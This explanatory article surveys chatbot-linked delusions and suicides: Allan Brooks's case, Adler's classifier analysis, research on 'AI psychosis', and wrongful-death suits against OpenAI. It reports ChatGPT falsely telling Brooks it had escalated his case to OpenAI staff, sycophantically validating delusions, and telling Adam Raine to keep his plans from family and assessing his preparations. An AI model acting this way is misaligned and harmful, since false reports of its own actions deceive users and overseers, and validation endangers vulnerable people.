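Another chatbot helped Brooks stop believing in the discovery. In late May, he described the work to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero. He confronted ChatGPT again, and after a long exchange it conceded that the discovery was not real.

The reporters gave excerpts from Brooks's conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and asked each to write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, confirming his breakthroughs. The experiment was small, used fewer than 20 messages of context at a time, and bypassed the companion software and safeguards of the consumer apps. Even so, it suggests that the accumulated conversation mattered at least as much as the choice of model, and that Gemini may not have succeeded simply because it was the better model. If so, returning to an earlier GPT-4o could not have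 removed the problem, and neither could replacing it with a competitor's model.

Experts disagreed about what had happened to Brooks. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. He was sleeping little, skipping meals and smoking more cannabis than usual, which can cause psychosis. Brooks disputed that cannabis had played a part, since he had smoked it for decades without such problems. The therapist he began seeing in July told the Times that he did not consider Brooks psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan worked from the transcript, while the therapist met Brooks but only after he had recovered, so neither of them examined him during the episode. (Research on the causes of such episodes was only beginning.)

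Altman had said that when conversations went in this direction, OpenAI tried to cut them off or suggest that the user think about something else. Vasan found no sign of this in what she read. According to the Times, ChatGPT responded to Brooks's distress only after he had stopped believing the delusion, when he told it that his mental health was far worse. It then suggested professional help and gave him a suicide hotline number.

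OpenAI told the newspaper it was improving the model's behavior with guidance from research and mental health experts. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research there, said the company wanted people to return regularly, but not to use ChatGPT for hours on end. In August, OpenAI announced break reminders for long sessions. Brooks later sued the company.

### What the support staff and classifiers did

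In October 2025, with Brooks's permission, Adler published his own analysis of the full transcript. He found that ChatGPT had also misled Brooks when, after the illusion broke, Brooks demanded that it report itself to OpenAI. The chatbot replied that it was escalating the conversation internally and that staff would review it as a serious incident. Adler knew of no such function, but the replies were so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had added one. According to Nolan, the company confirmed that it had not. A less persistent user might have stopped after those replies, believing he had reported the problem.

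Brooks also sent OpenAI's support staff a detailed complaint, which the company rarely gets from a user about this kind of harm. He told them that ChatGPT had severely affected him psychologically and included excerpts from the conversation. The first replies were formulaic. One explained how to change the name that ChatGPT used for him, according to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. Adler found that support staff had neither dealt with the delusions nor passed the case to the Trust & Safety team. Eventually, a reply that seemed to come from a person acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards."

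Adler then tested whether software could have found the problem sooner. Earlier that year, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had released classifiers that label sycophancy and related behavior in a chatbot's messages. When Adler ran them on the transcript, they labeled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness.

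He concluded that OpenAI had tools that could detect the behavior but had not connected them to the rest of its safety system. Landymore notes that the company had not said whether it was using them. If OpenAI had been using them, a reviewer could have seen the pattern while Brooks was still delusional.

The percentages alone don't show how well the classifiers would work as an alarm, because Adler applied them to a conversation already known to have gone badly. Agreement and praise are also common when a chatbot helps a student with an essay, so in ordinary use many of the classifiers' flags could be false alarms. A practical system would need a threshold that separates Brooks from such a student, perhaps by combining the labels with the length of the conversation and signs that the user was losing sleep. Adler's result is a strong reason to build and test such a system.

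He also recommended better-staffed support teams and gentle prompts for users to end long sessions and start new chats. A new chat removes much of the context that keeps a delusion going, as the exchange with Gemini showed, but the benefit would be smaller with cross-chat memory turned on.

OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress, strengthened its safeguards and begun encouraging users to take breaks. In its reply, OpenAI did not dispute Adler's findings about the classifiers or the support staff.

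### The New York Times investigation

In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported how these events looked from inside OpenAI, drawing on the Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, including executives, safety engineers and researchers. Some spoke with the company's approval, while others asked for anonymity because they feared for their jobs. The Times was suing OpenAI over its use of copyrighted work, as it had disclosed in its article on Brooks.

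The reporters had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital, and three died. Researchers cited by Nolan in October had counted at least 17 reported cases of delusional spirals across all chatbots, but the Times also counted other kinds of crises, such as a California teenager's suicidal thoughts.

Neither number measures how common the problem was. Reporters miss anyone who recovered quietly or never recognized the delusion. Some of the 50 might have had a crisis anyway, since any group of hundreds of millions of people includes many with severe mental illness. Still, the cases were too numerous and too similar to dismiss as a few odd anecdotes.

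Altman said that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states." Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggested that 5% to 15% of people could be prone to delusional thinking. Most people who might be vulnerable will never be harmed by a chatbot, but a company that planned only for users with a diagnosis would have overlooked Brooks, who had none.

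Some OpenAI employees had worried about emotional dependence before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, OpenAI supplied the language model behind Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and many users fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the technology responded to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes received disturbing, detailed guidance. She and others thought the arrangement with Replika was risky, but some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

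Her warning concerned an older model and another company's app, so it did not predict the failure of April 2025 in any detail. The objections to HH were closer to the event and more specific, and the company overruled them because of the A/B results. OpenAI did change course afterward. In June, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told staff how his team was trying to make ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users, and in August the company replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. (It soon restored GPT-4o for paying users who missed it.)

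Growth remained a priority. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

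OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company was building ChatGPT to help people thrive and paid attention to whether they returned because this showed that the product was useful. The reported memo contained no instruction to weaken a safeguard, and better search or faster answers could also bring people back every day. But six months earlier, OpenAI had decided to release HH partly because users were more likely to return to it daily.

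## What studies show about chatbots and delusions

News reports of mental health crises among ChatGPT users cannot show how much the chatbot contributed. Researchers have since looked for better evidence in patient records, chat logs and simulations.

People often mean different things by "AI psychosis." *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard American diagnostic manual, which defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence." Psychosis is a broader condition in which delusions may occur alongside hallucinations, disorganized thought and difficulty functioning. Many people in the reported cases had delusions without clear signs of the other symptoms.

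### Four claims about cause

A 2026 review in *Lancet Psychiatry*, quoted in Mint's *The dangers of sycophantic AI*, concluded that chatbots might amplify delusions in vulnerable users, but that it was unclear whether they could cause psychosis in people with no existing vulnerability.

A more modest claim is that chatbots make an existing illness worse. For example, a man whose schizophrenia is under control might ask a chatbot whether his medication is poisoning him, get a sympathetic answer, and stop taking the medication.

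Chatbots may also change what delusions are about without making them more likely. People with psychosis have incorporated new technologies into their delusions for more than a century, according to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, in some cases through invisible wires attached to the bed. Someone who would have feared such a machine then might now believe that ChatGPT is conscious and has chosen them.

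Finally, people who are already becoming ill may be drawn to chatbots. A woman entering a manic episode might sleep three hours a night and spend the rest of it talking to ChatGPT because everyone else is asleep. Her heavy use would then be a symptom, even though her family would notice it before they noticed the illness.

These claims can all be true, even of the same person, but they require different responses. If chatbots make healthy people ill, the company needs to change the model for everyone. If chatbots mostly attract people who are already unwell, the model may be doing little damage, and the company could do more good by treating very heavy use as a warning sign.

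### How many cases coincidence would produce

Psychosis is common enough that many people will develop it while using any popular product. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of first diagnoses among people aged 18 to 64 and estimated 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7).

If 800 million adults used a chatbot for a year and it had no effect on their mental health, about 213,000 of them would still develop a psychotic disorder for the first time, or roughly 4,000 a week. Many would be using the chatbot as they became ill, and some of their relatives would later find disturbing conversations.

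The calculation is rough because nearly four-fifths of the studies came from Europe and rates varied widely between places. It also leaves out relapses among people who were already ill, which would add to the total, and people like Allan Brooks, who was never diagnosed with psychosis.

A few hundred known cases are weak evidence that chatbots cause psychosis, but a real effect would also be easy to miss. If the chatbot raised the rate by 5%, it would cause more than 10,000 extra cases a year, and nobody counting news reports could tell them apart from the 213,000 that would have happened anyway.

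### What clinicians have found

Case reports can show in detail how chatbot use relates to a patient's illness. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to a London emergency department after a week of insomnia, confusion and bizarre behavior. She had grandiose delusions and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages from the previous three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. But she also had cold symptoms, a rapid heartbeat and a mild fever, so her doctors had to investigate physical causes.

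*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* concludes that the chatbot was not the main cause of a patient's psychosis, but that it interacted with other factors to affect the patient's behavior, mental state and engagement with treatment. This is good evidence that a chatbot can complicate an illness, though one case cannot show how often that happens.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, predicted in 2023 that chatbots could reinforce delusions in people prone to psychosis. He and two colleagues later searched the health records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. They found 181 notes mentioning chatbots, Futurism reported, and identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have been harmful. Worsened delusions were the most common problem, but the notes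 also described possible worsening of mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

Those 38 patients are about 0.07% of the total. This is probably an undercount, since a chatbot appears in the notes only if someone brings it up and a clinician writes it down. All the patients already had a mental illness, so the search mostly tests whether chatbots make existing illness worse. It also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how these patients would have fared without chatbots.

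A newer American study does have comparison groups. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes contained relevant mentions of AI. In 28 of them, chatbot use appeared to worsen their psychosis. Another 17 had used a chatbot for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes, and the other 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

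Of the 28 patients whose chatbot use appeared harmful, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the ordinary users and about 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. The paper suggests that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. Another possible explanation is that clinicians ask new patients more questions about their recent lives and so hear more about chatbots.

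A first episode doesn't mean the person was previously healthy. Most of the 28 had received psychiatric medication or outpatient treatment before, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers classified the chatbot as an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases and as the subject of the delusion in six. It appeared to have triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. These judgments rest on clinicians' notes and a rating system that nobody has validated clinically, but they support the claim that chatbots worsen illness more than the claim that they cause it.

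*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports collected between August 2025 and February 2026 by the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots have harmed them. About half the reports came from the affected people and half from relatives, partners or others who knew them. Clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of these the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Grandiose delusions were more common than persecutory ones, and 47 of the 102 people believed the AI was conscious.

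The clinicians suspected a new mental illness in 45% of the reports and a worsening of an existing one in 11%. Earlier psychosis appeared in 5.9%. The form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses, so these figures may not mean that chatbots mostly harm people who were previously well. Among people reporting their own experiences, 55% had a previous psychiatric diagnosis and 8% had one of a psychotic disorder. The raters also agreed poorly on which illnesses were new.

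The American and British research teams drew on groups selected in nearly opposite ways. A psychiatric service is likely to see people with a long medical history, while a support group attracts people who already blame a chatbot. Researchers cannot estimate from either group what share of all cases involves previously healthy people.

In the 86 support-group reports that gave a date, harm mostly began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update and expanded ChatGPT's memory in April, though growing use might also explain the pattern. The update was live for only a few days, so it could not have caused six months of cases by itself. The form also opened in August, soon after the first wave of news stories, when people would have remembered recent experiences best.

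### What the chat logs show

Chat logs let researchers see what a chatbot wrote before and after a person's beliefs changed. Moore and colleagues obtained logs from 19 people, many of them from the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. All 19 logs showed signs of delusional thinking, and about half involved pseudoscientific theories like Brooks's. Of the chats in the logs, 81% were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5.

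The team developed 28 labels for behaviors such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be conscious, and used Google's Gemini to apply them to every message. Gemini's labels matched those of the majority of human raters in 78% of 560 sampled checks. The percentages are therefore approximate, and some labels are much less reliable than others.

The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. These behaviors tended to occur in longer conversations. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as it did after other messages. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to receive it.

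The safeguards also worked inconsistently. The researchers checked every message that Gemini had labeled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, but encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in only 17% of cases. Most of the paper says they encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, but one passage gives 17%, possibly through confusion with the rate of discouragement.

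The study covered 19 severe cases and had no comparison group, so its results don't show which behaviors distinguish a dangerous conversation from a harmless one. Someone writing a novel with ChatGPT might also talk with it for hours and receive extravagant praise.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) is a separate analysis of logs from 19 people. The researchers tested whether the chatbots influenced the users or only echoed them. They built a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later delusional messages more likely, with an effect that fades over time. The model has four paths of influence: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each of them to their own later messages. When the researchers removed the path from chatbot to user, the model fitted the logs much less well.

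The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but brief, losing half its strength in about half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user started weaker but lasted longer, and it exceeded the user's influence after about two turns. Averaged over the logs, the chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest. Its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would also be delusional.

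This fits Brooks's case, in which repeated requests for a reality check failed. It also suggests that developers could train and test models on correcting themselves after endorsing something false, which is a more specific fix than making them less agreeable.

The analysis still doesn't prove that chatbots caused the users' delusions. It tests for what economists call Granger causality, which means that one series of events helps predict another better than the second series' own history does alone. Suppose a man is becoming manic, and the chatbot's replies grow stranger as his messages do. The automatic labels missed about a fifth of the users' delusional messages, so the chatbot's replies could contain clues to his condition that the labels on his own messages lacked. The replies would then help predict his next message even if they had no effect on him.

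The Claude study by Sharma and colleagues covers a much broader group of users. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe user vulnerability. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 with such signs.

The potential for harm was greater in conversations with vulnerable users. This could mean that Claude responded less safely to them or that they brought more false beliefs to the conversation. The study also measured distorted beliefs, which are a much broader category than delusions. But the averages may understate the risk in personal conversations, because about 40% of the interactions were about software development, where the risk was minimal.

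### Tests with simulated users

In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) created a test called psychosis-bench, which gives each model the same simulated users, who develop delusions over 12 turns. It measures whether the model confirms the delusion, helps the user do something harmful, and offers suitable safety advice. All the models they tested showed some tendency to perpetuate delusions.

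The paper concludes that all current models have "psychogenic potential," meaning they could induce psychosis. The test cannot establish this, because a simulated user cannot become ill. It does show that the models give replies that could plausibly reinforce a delusion. The paper argues that longer conversations would probably be worse, and acknowledges that the test used a modest number of scenarios.

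Simulations are more useful for comparing models. Bergson and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4o performed particularly badly in extended conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional claims. So a developer can change this behavior by changing the model. It is less certain that the change helps a delusional person. Mehta and colleagues point out that directly contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, so a model could score well by disagreeing without changing anyone's mind.

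### Why a rational user could also spiral

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that even someone who is neither ill nor careless could be misled this badly. The model's imaginary user is an ideal Bayesian, who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are, and at first thinks both answers are equally likely.

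Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 60% confident that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, such as that day's news stories. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report. An impartial chatbot picks one piece at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion that the user just stated, even if it has to make something up.
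4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial, and the next round begins.

Under this assumption, each report that vaccines are dangerous multiplies her odds for that claim by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. One such report raises her confidence from 50% to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. She is then more likely to say that vaccines are dangerous, which leads a sycophantic chatbot to supply more such reports. Once she has seen twelve more misleading reports than accurate ones, she is over 99% confident in the false belief, the threshold for what the paper calls a catastrophic spiral.

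The study varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot but significantly more common when 10% of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users spiraled. A chatbot that made things up at random caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one, which shows that the feedback between user and chatbot adds to the harm from false information.

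Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. One was a chatbot that could choose which facts to report but could not invent any. It caused fewer spirals but did not eliminate them, because true facts can still mislead. In the model, when two pieces of evidence are available, there is a 64% chance that at least one points the wrong way. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a fully sycophantic chatbot can therefore support her with a true report that often, compared with 40% of the time for an impartial one. Once she is more than about 71% confident in the false belief, the sycophantic chatbot will on average give her more misleading reports than accurate ones.

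The other remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so that she also estimated how much to trust it. This reduced spirals considerably, and very sycophantic chatbots became less dangerous because she soon noticed their sycophancy. But chatbots that were sycophantic in 10% to 50% of their replies still caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one. Combining the remedies did not remove the risk either, because a chatbot that selects true facts is harder to detect than one that makes facts up. On this model, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes would help, but would not be a substitute for training it to be less sycophantic.

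The model doesn't show that chatbots cause psychosis. The user in the model has no friends, doctor or search engine to consult. She would also abandon her false belief if she received enough good evidence, whereas a clinical delusion resists such evidence. The model is better at explaining how someone like Brooks could reach a false conclusion without being ill. It also weakens the argument that users who spiral into false beliefs must have been irrational to begin with.

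### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be to randomly assign people to a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot for several months and count how many developed delusions. Mehta and colleagues say that deliberately provoking such episodes would be unethical. Researchers can run trials of chatbots they expect to help people. Moore and colleagues cite one in which a chatbot built for therapy reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list. That trial provides little evidence about psychosis or general-purpose chatbots.

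Companies already run a less controlled version of the ideal experiment in their A/B tests. If users agreed to let independent researchers link the chatbot version they received to their health records, the researchers could compare rates of psychosis between the two groups. People who are becoming ill may use chatbots more, but random assignment would spread them evenly between the groups.

At the incidence that Jongsma and colleagues found, a one-month test would need about a million users in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the rate, and nearly 20 million to detect a 20% increase. Researchers would also need to follow people afterward, since an illness that begins during the month might not be diagnosed until much later. And the test would only compare two versions of a chatbot, so it would miss any harm that both cause equally.

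A cohort study could use fewer people by recruiting those at higher risk, such as young adults with early symptoms. Researchers would measure their symptoms and sleep before any crisis, collect their chat logs with consent, and follow them for several years. If heavy chatbot use usually came before new symptoms, and people using more sycophantic chatbots fared worse than similar people using less sycophantic ones, the case for causation would be much stronger. If sleep loss and unusual beliefs usually came first, heavy use would look more like a symptom. Morrin and colleagues and Bergson and colleagues have called for such prospective research.

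## The 2025 wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Seven more suits followed in November and another in December. In these cases, courts have to decide whether a chatbot contributed to one person's injury or death, and they can use that person's chat history to do so. That question is narrower than how often chatbots contribute to delusions or suicide, which researchers may need years to learn.

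### Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT

The family's account comes from two filings by the law firm Edelson PC, the *Complaint* of August 26, 2025, and the *First Amended Complaint* of October 22. Both quote parts of Adam's chat history. OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint used selective portions of the chats that need more context.

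Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. He asked about geometry, chemistry, how universities compared and the rules for teenage drivers. Late that fall he told it that he felt lonely, anxious and unable to feel happy, and that he had felt nothing after the deaths of his dog and his grandmother. ChatGPT explained that numbness can be the brain's way of protecting itself and offered to keep talking. The Raines complain that it did not suggest a mental health professional.

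In December, Adam wrote that he found it calming to know he could end his life if something went terribly wrong. ChatGPT told him there was no shame in the feeling and that many anxious people take comfort in imagining an "escape hatch." A reviewer who saw only this reply might have found it sympathetic. The Raines argue that a person he trusted might have shown concern and urged him to get help.

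According to the family, ChatGPT gave Adam detailed answers about suicide methods from January 2025, sometimes with crisis resources. In March he uploaded photographs of injuries from suicide attempts, and the conversation continued. By then he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, up from less than one in December.

Some of the quoted replies discouraged Adam from turning to other people. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of him that Adam let him see. In late March, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and proposed making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you." This exchange is especially damaging to OpenAI because Adam had just described a way for his family to intervene.

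Five days before his death, Adam told ChatGPT that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT replied that this did not mean he owed them his survival, and offered to help him write a note. Early on April 11, he sent a photograph of his preparations and asked whether they would work. ChatGPT assessed them and offered to help improve them, while also inviting him to talk about why he was asking. His mother found him dead a few hours later.

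Adam's last messages to ChatGPT explicitly mentioned death, while Sewell Setzer's last messages to his Character.AI character never did. ChatGPT's reply referred to a date Adam had earlier given for his suicide. If the excerpts are accurate, the model had the context it needed to recognize the danger.

### What OpenAI's moderation system detected

OpenAI has classifiers that score text and images for categories such as self-harm and violence. The Raines allege that these classifiers analyzed every message and image in Adam's chats, and their amended complaint gives these figures:

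| Measure | Figure alleged |
|---|---|
| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 |
| Messages with a self-harm flag | 377 |
| Flags with more than 50% confidence | 181 |
| Flags with more than 90% confidence | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | More than 20 |
| Self-harm score of Adam's last photograph | 0% |

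The family emphasizes that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did. This comparison is weaker than it looks because ChatGPT's replies are usually longer than a user's messages, and recommending a suicide hotline also counts as a mention.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, a commentary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, says that perhaps the most startling claim in the case is that OpenAI failed to act on what it could detect. A company has good reason not to react strongly to a single flag, because most flags for a rare danger are false alarms. But a user with 20 flags a week, rising over several months, is much more likely to be in danger than a user with one. Some novelists and crisis counselors might produce a similar pattern, so a human reviewer would still need to read the conversation.

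The score of 0% for the last photograph shows the opposite weakness, because the classifier missed the most dangerous image Adam sent even though his earlier messages made its meaning clear. The Raines also cite OpenAI's claim that its moderation tool can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy, but accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. If one message in 1,000 concerned self-harm, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

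The family says OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's decline in real time. This matters because a company that detected a danger is more blameworthy than one that only could have. If the moderation scores came from running his saved messages through the moderation tool after his death, they would show only what OpenAI could have detected.

According to the amended complaint, OpenAI never stopped any of Adam's conversations. The Raines contrast this with copyright, where ChatGPT refuses to reproduce song lyrics or the full text of a book. ChatGPT also refused to make an image of a public figure for Adam. These refusals show that OpenAI could make its chatbot decline a type of request, which is relevant to ChatGPT's answers about suicide methods. But they aren't evidence that OpenAI ended conversations on other topics, since the refusal Adam received ended with an offer to help with something else.

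### The claim that OpenAI loosened its rules

In October, the Raines added the more serious accusation that OpenAI had deliberately removed a protection for people in crisis. They based it on three versions of the company's published rules for how its models should behave.

OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm." On May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec. The Model Spec instructed the model to give users with mental health problems a space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources where appropriate. It also instructed the model not to "change or quit the conversation." A revision on February 12, 2025, left self-harm off the list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

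The Raines say the 2022 guidelines barred any discussion of suicide. The quoted text is narrower. It covers content that promotes self-harm, which someone who confesses to suicidal thoughts is not asking for. The February 2025 rules still said the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm," and gave self-harm instructions as an example of harm it might cause. Many of the worst replies attributed to ChatGPT would therefore have broken the rules in force at the time.

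The family's stronger argument concerns the combined effect of the rules. A model trained to stay in the conversation, validate feelings and avoid judgment may gradually come to agree with a suicidal user, even if another rule forbids it. ChatGPT's reply that Adam did not owe his parents his survival acknowledged his feelings, reassured him and offered to continue, in the order the Raines say the Model Spec encouraged.

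The dates provide only limited support. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and the Raines say his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold after the February revision. But they also say ChatGPT had begun discussing methods by January. The May 2024 change came before Adam became a regular user, so his history can't show what would have happened to him under the older rules.

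According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, a member of OpenAI's safety team told The New York Times that users who mention suicide find it jarring when the chatbot cuts them off. The company therefore trained ChatGPT to continue these conversations while directing users to resources such as helplines. This reasoning justifies continuing the conversation, but not answering questions about suicide methods.

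### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its response on November 25, 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said his full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. OpenAI also said he was taking medication that could worsen such thoughts, according to All Global News' *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*.

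The family's own filing confirms part of this by quoting a message in which Adam says he has been suicidal since he was about 11. This makes it harder to argue that ChatGPT created the danger. It also means he had lived with suicidal thoughts for about five years before the months in which he discussed them with ChatGPT every day.

Insurance Journal (2025) reported OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help from "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times. If each referral followed a different flagged message, 100 referrals would cover a little over a quarter of the 377 flagged messages. The total does not show when the referrals came or whether the same replies also contained harmful information, and a hotline number does little to offset a reply that asks a teenager not to let his family find out.

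The company also argued that, to the extent anything could be said to have caused Adam's death, his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had contributed to it, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Its court filing said he broke its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm and bypassing its safety measures, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*. OpenAI also cited a term under which users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*.

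The claim that this use was unforeseeable is the weakest part of OpenAI's answer. OpenAI had written rules for how ChatGPT should respond to suicidal users, so it expected that some users would be suicidal. The argument that Adam bypassed safeguards could be stronger if the transcripts show that he repeatedly disguised his questions, for example as research for a story. A jury would then have to decide whether a product that millions of teenagers use should have safeguards that a determined 16-year-old can't bypass.

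Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* reports that OpenAI invoked Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for other people's posts, although OpenAI's own model had generated the replies at issue.

Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, said OpenAI had failed to explain Adam's final hours, when ChatGPT encouraged him and offered to write a suicide note. The company had submitted the full transcripts to the court under seal. In December, it said the Raines had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

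### The seven suits of November 2025

The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven further suits in November. Their clients said they or their relatives had started using ChatGPT for general help with tasks like schoolwork, recipes or work. The groups alleged that ChatGPT then became "a psychologically manipulative presence," reinforced delusions and in some cases acted as a "suicide coach," as Hindustan Times reported. OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings and that it trained ChatGPT to recognize distress, calm conversations and guide people toward real-world support.

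Four of the suits concern people who died, including Zane Shamblin, who was 23. The plaintiffs in the other three are suing over their own injuries. They include Allan Brooks, the Canadian recruiter who came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery, and Jacob Irwin, whose case appears in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025). All Global News instead counts three suicides and four psychotic episodes, perhaps because it classed one of the deaths as psychosis.

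Survivors can testify in their own lawsuits. Brooks, for example, can describe what he believed, when he began to doubt it and what changed his mind. Doctors can examine him, and OpenAI's lawyers can question him about his sleep, his cannabis use and his life before May 2025. Because Zane Shamblin and Adam Raine died, their families must rely on messages, medical records and the memories of others.

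The injury itself, however, is easier to dispute in a delusion case than in a death case, since a death is certain even if its cause is not. OpenAI could argue that Brooks suffered no psychiatric injury, citing his therapist, who did not consider him psychotic. It could also argue that he had an illness with other causes, citing the psychiatrist who saw signs of mania.

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

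In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then himself. That December, lawyers filed a suit against OpenAI for wrongful death and negligence. According to Hindustan Times, they argued that ChatGPT had encouraged Soelberg and convinced him to act, intensified his mental health crisis and failed to guide him to professional help. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the filing.

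The case alleges harm to someone who took no part in the chats. Adams's son was the one using ChatGPT, so OpenAI cannot argue that she misused it, ignored its referrals or accepted its terms in those chats. Many of the defenses it raised against the Raines therefore don't apply to her.

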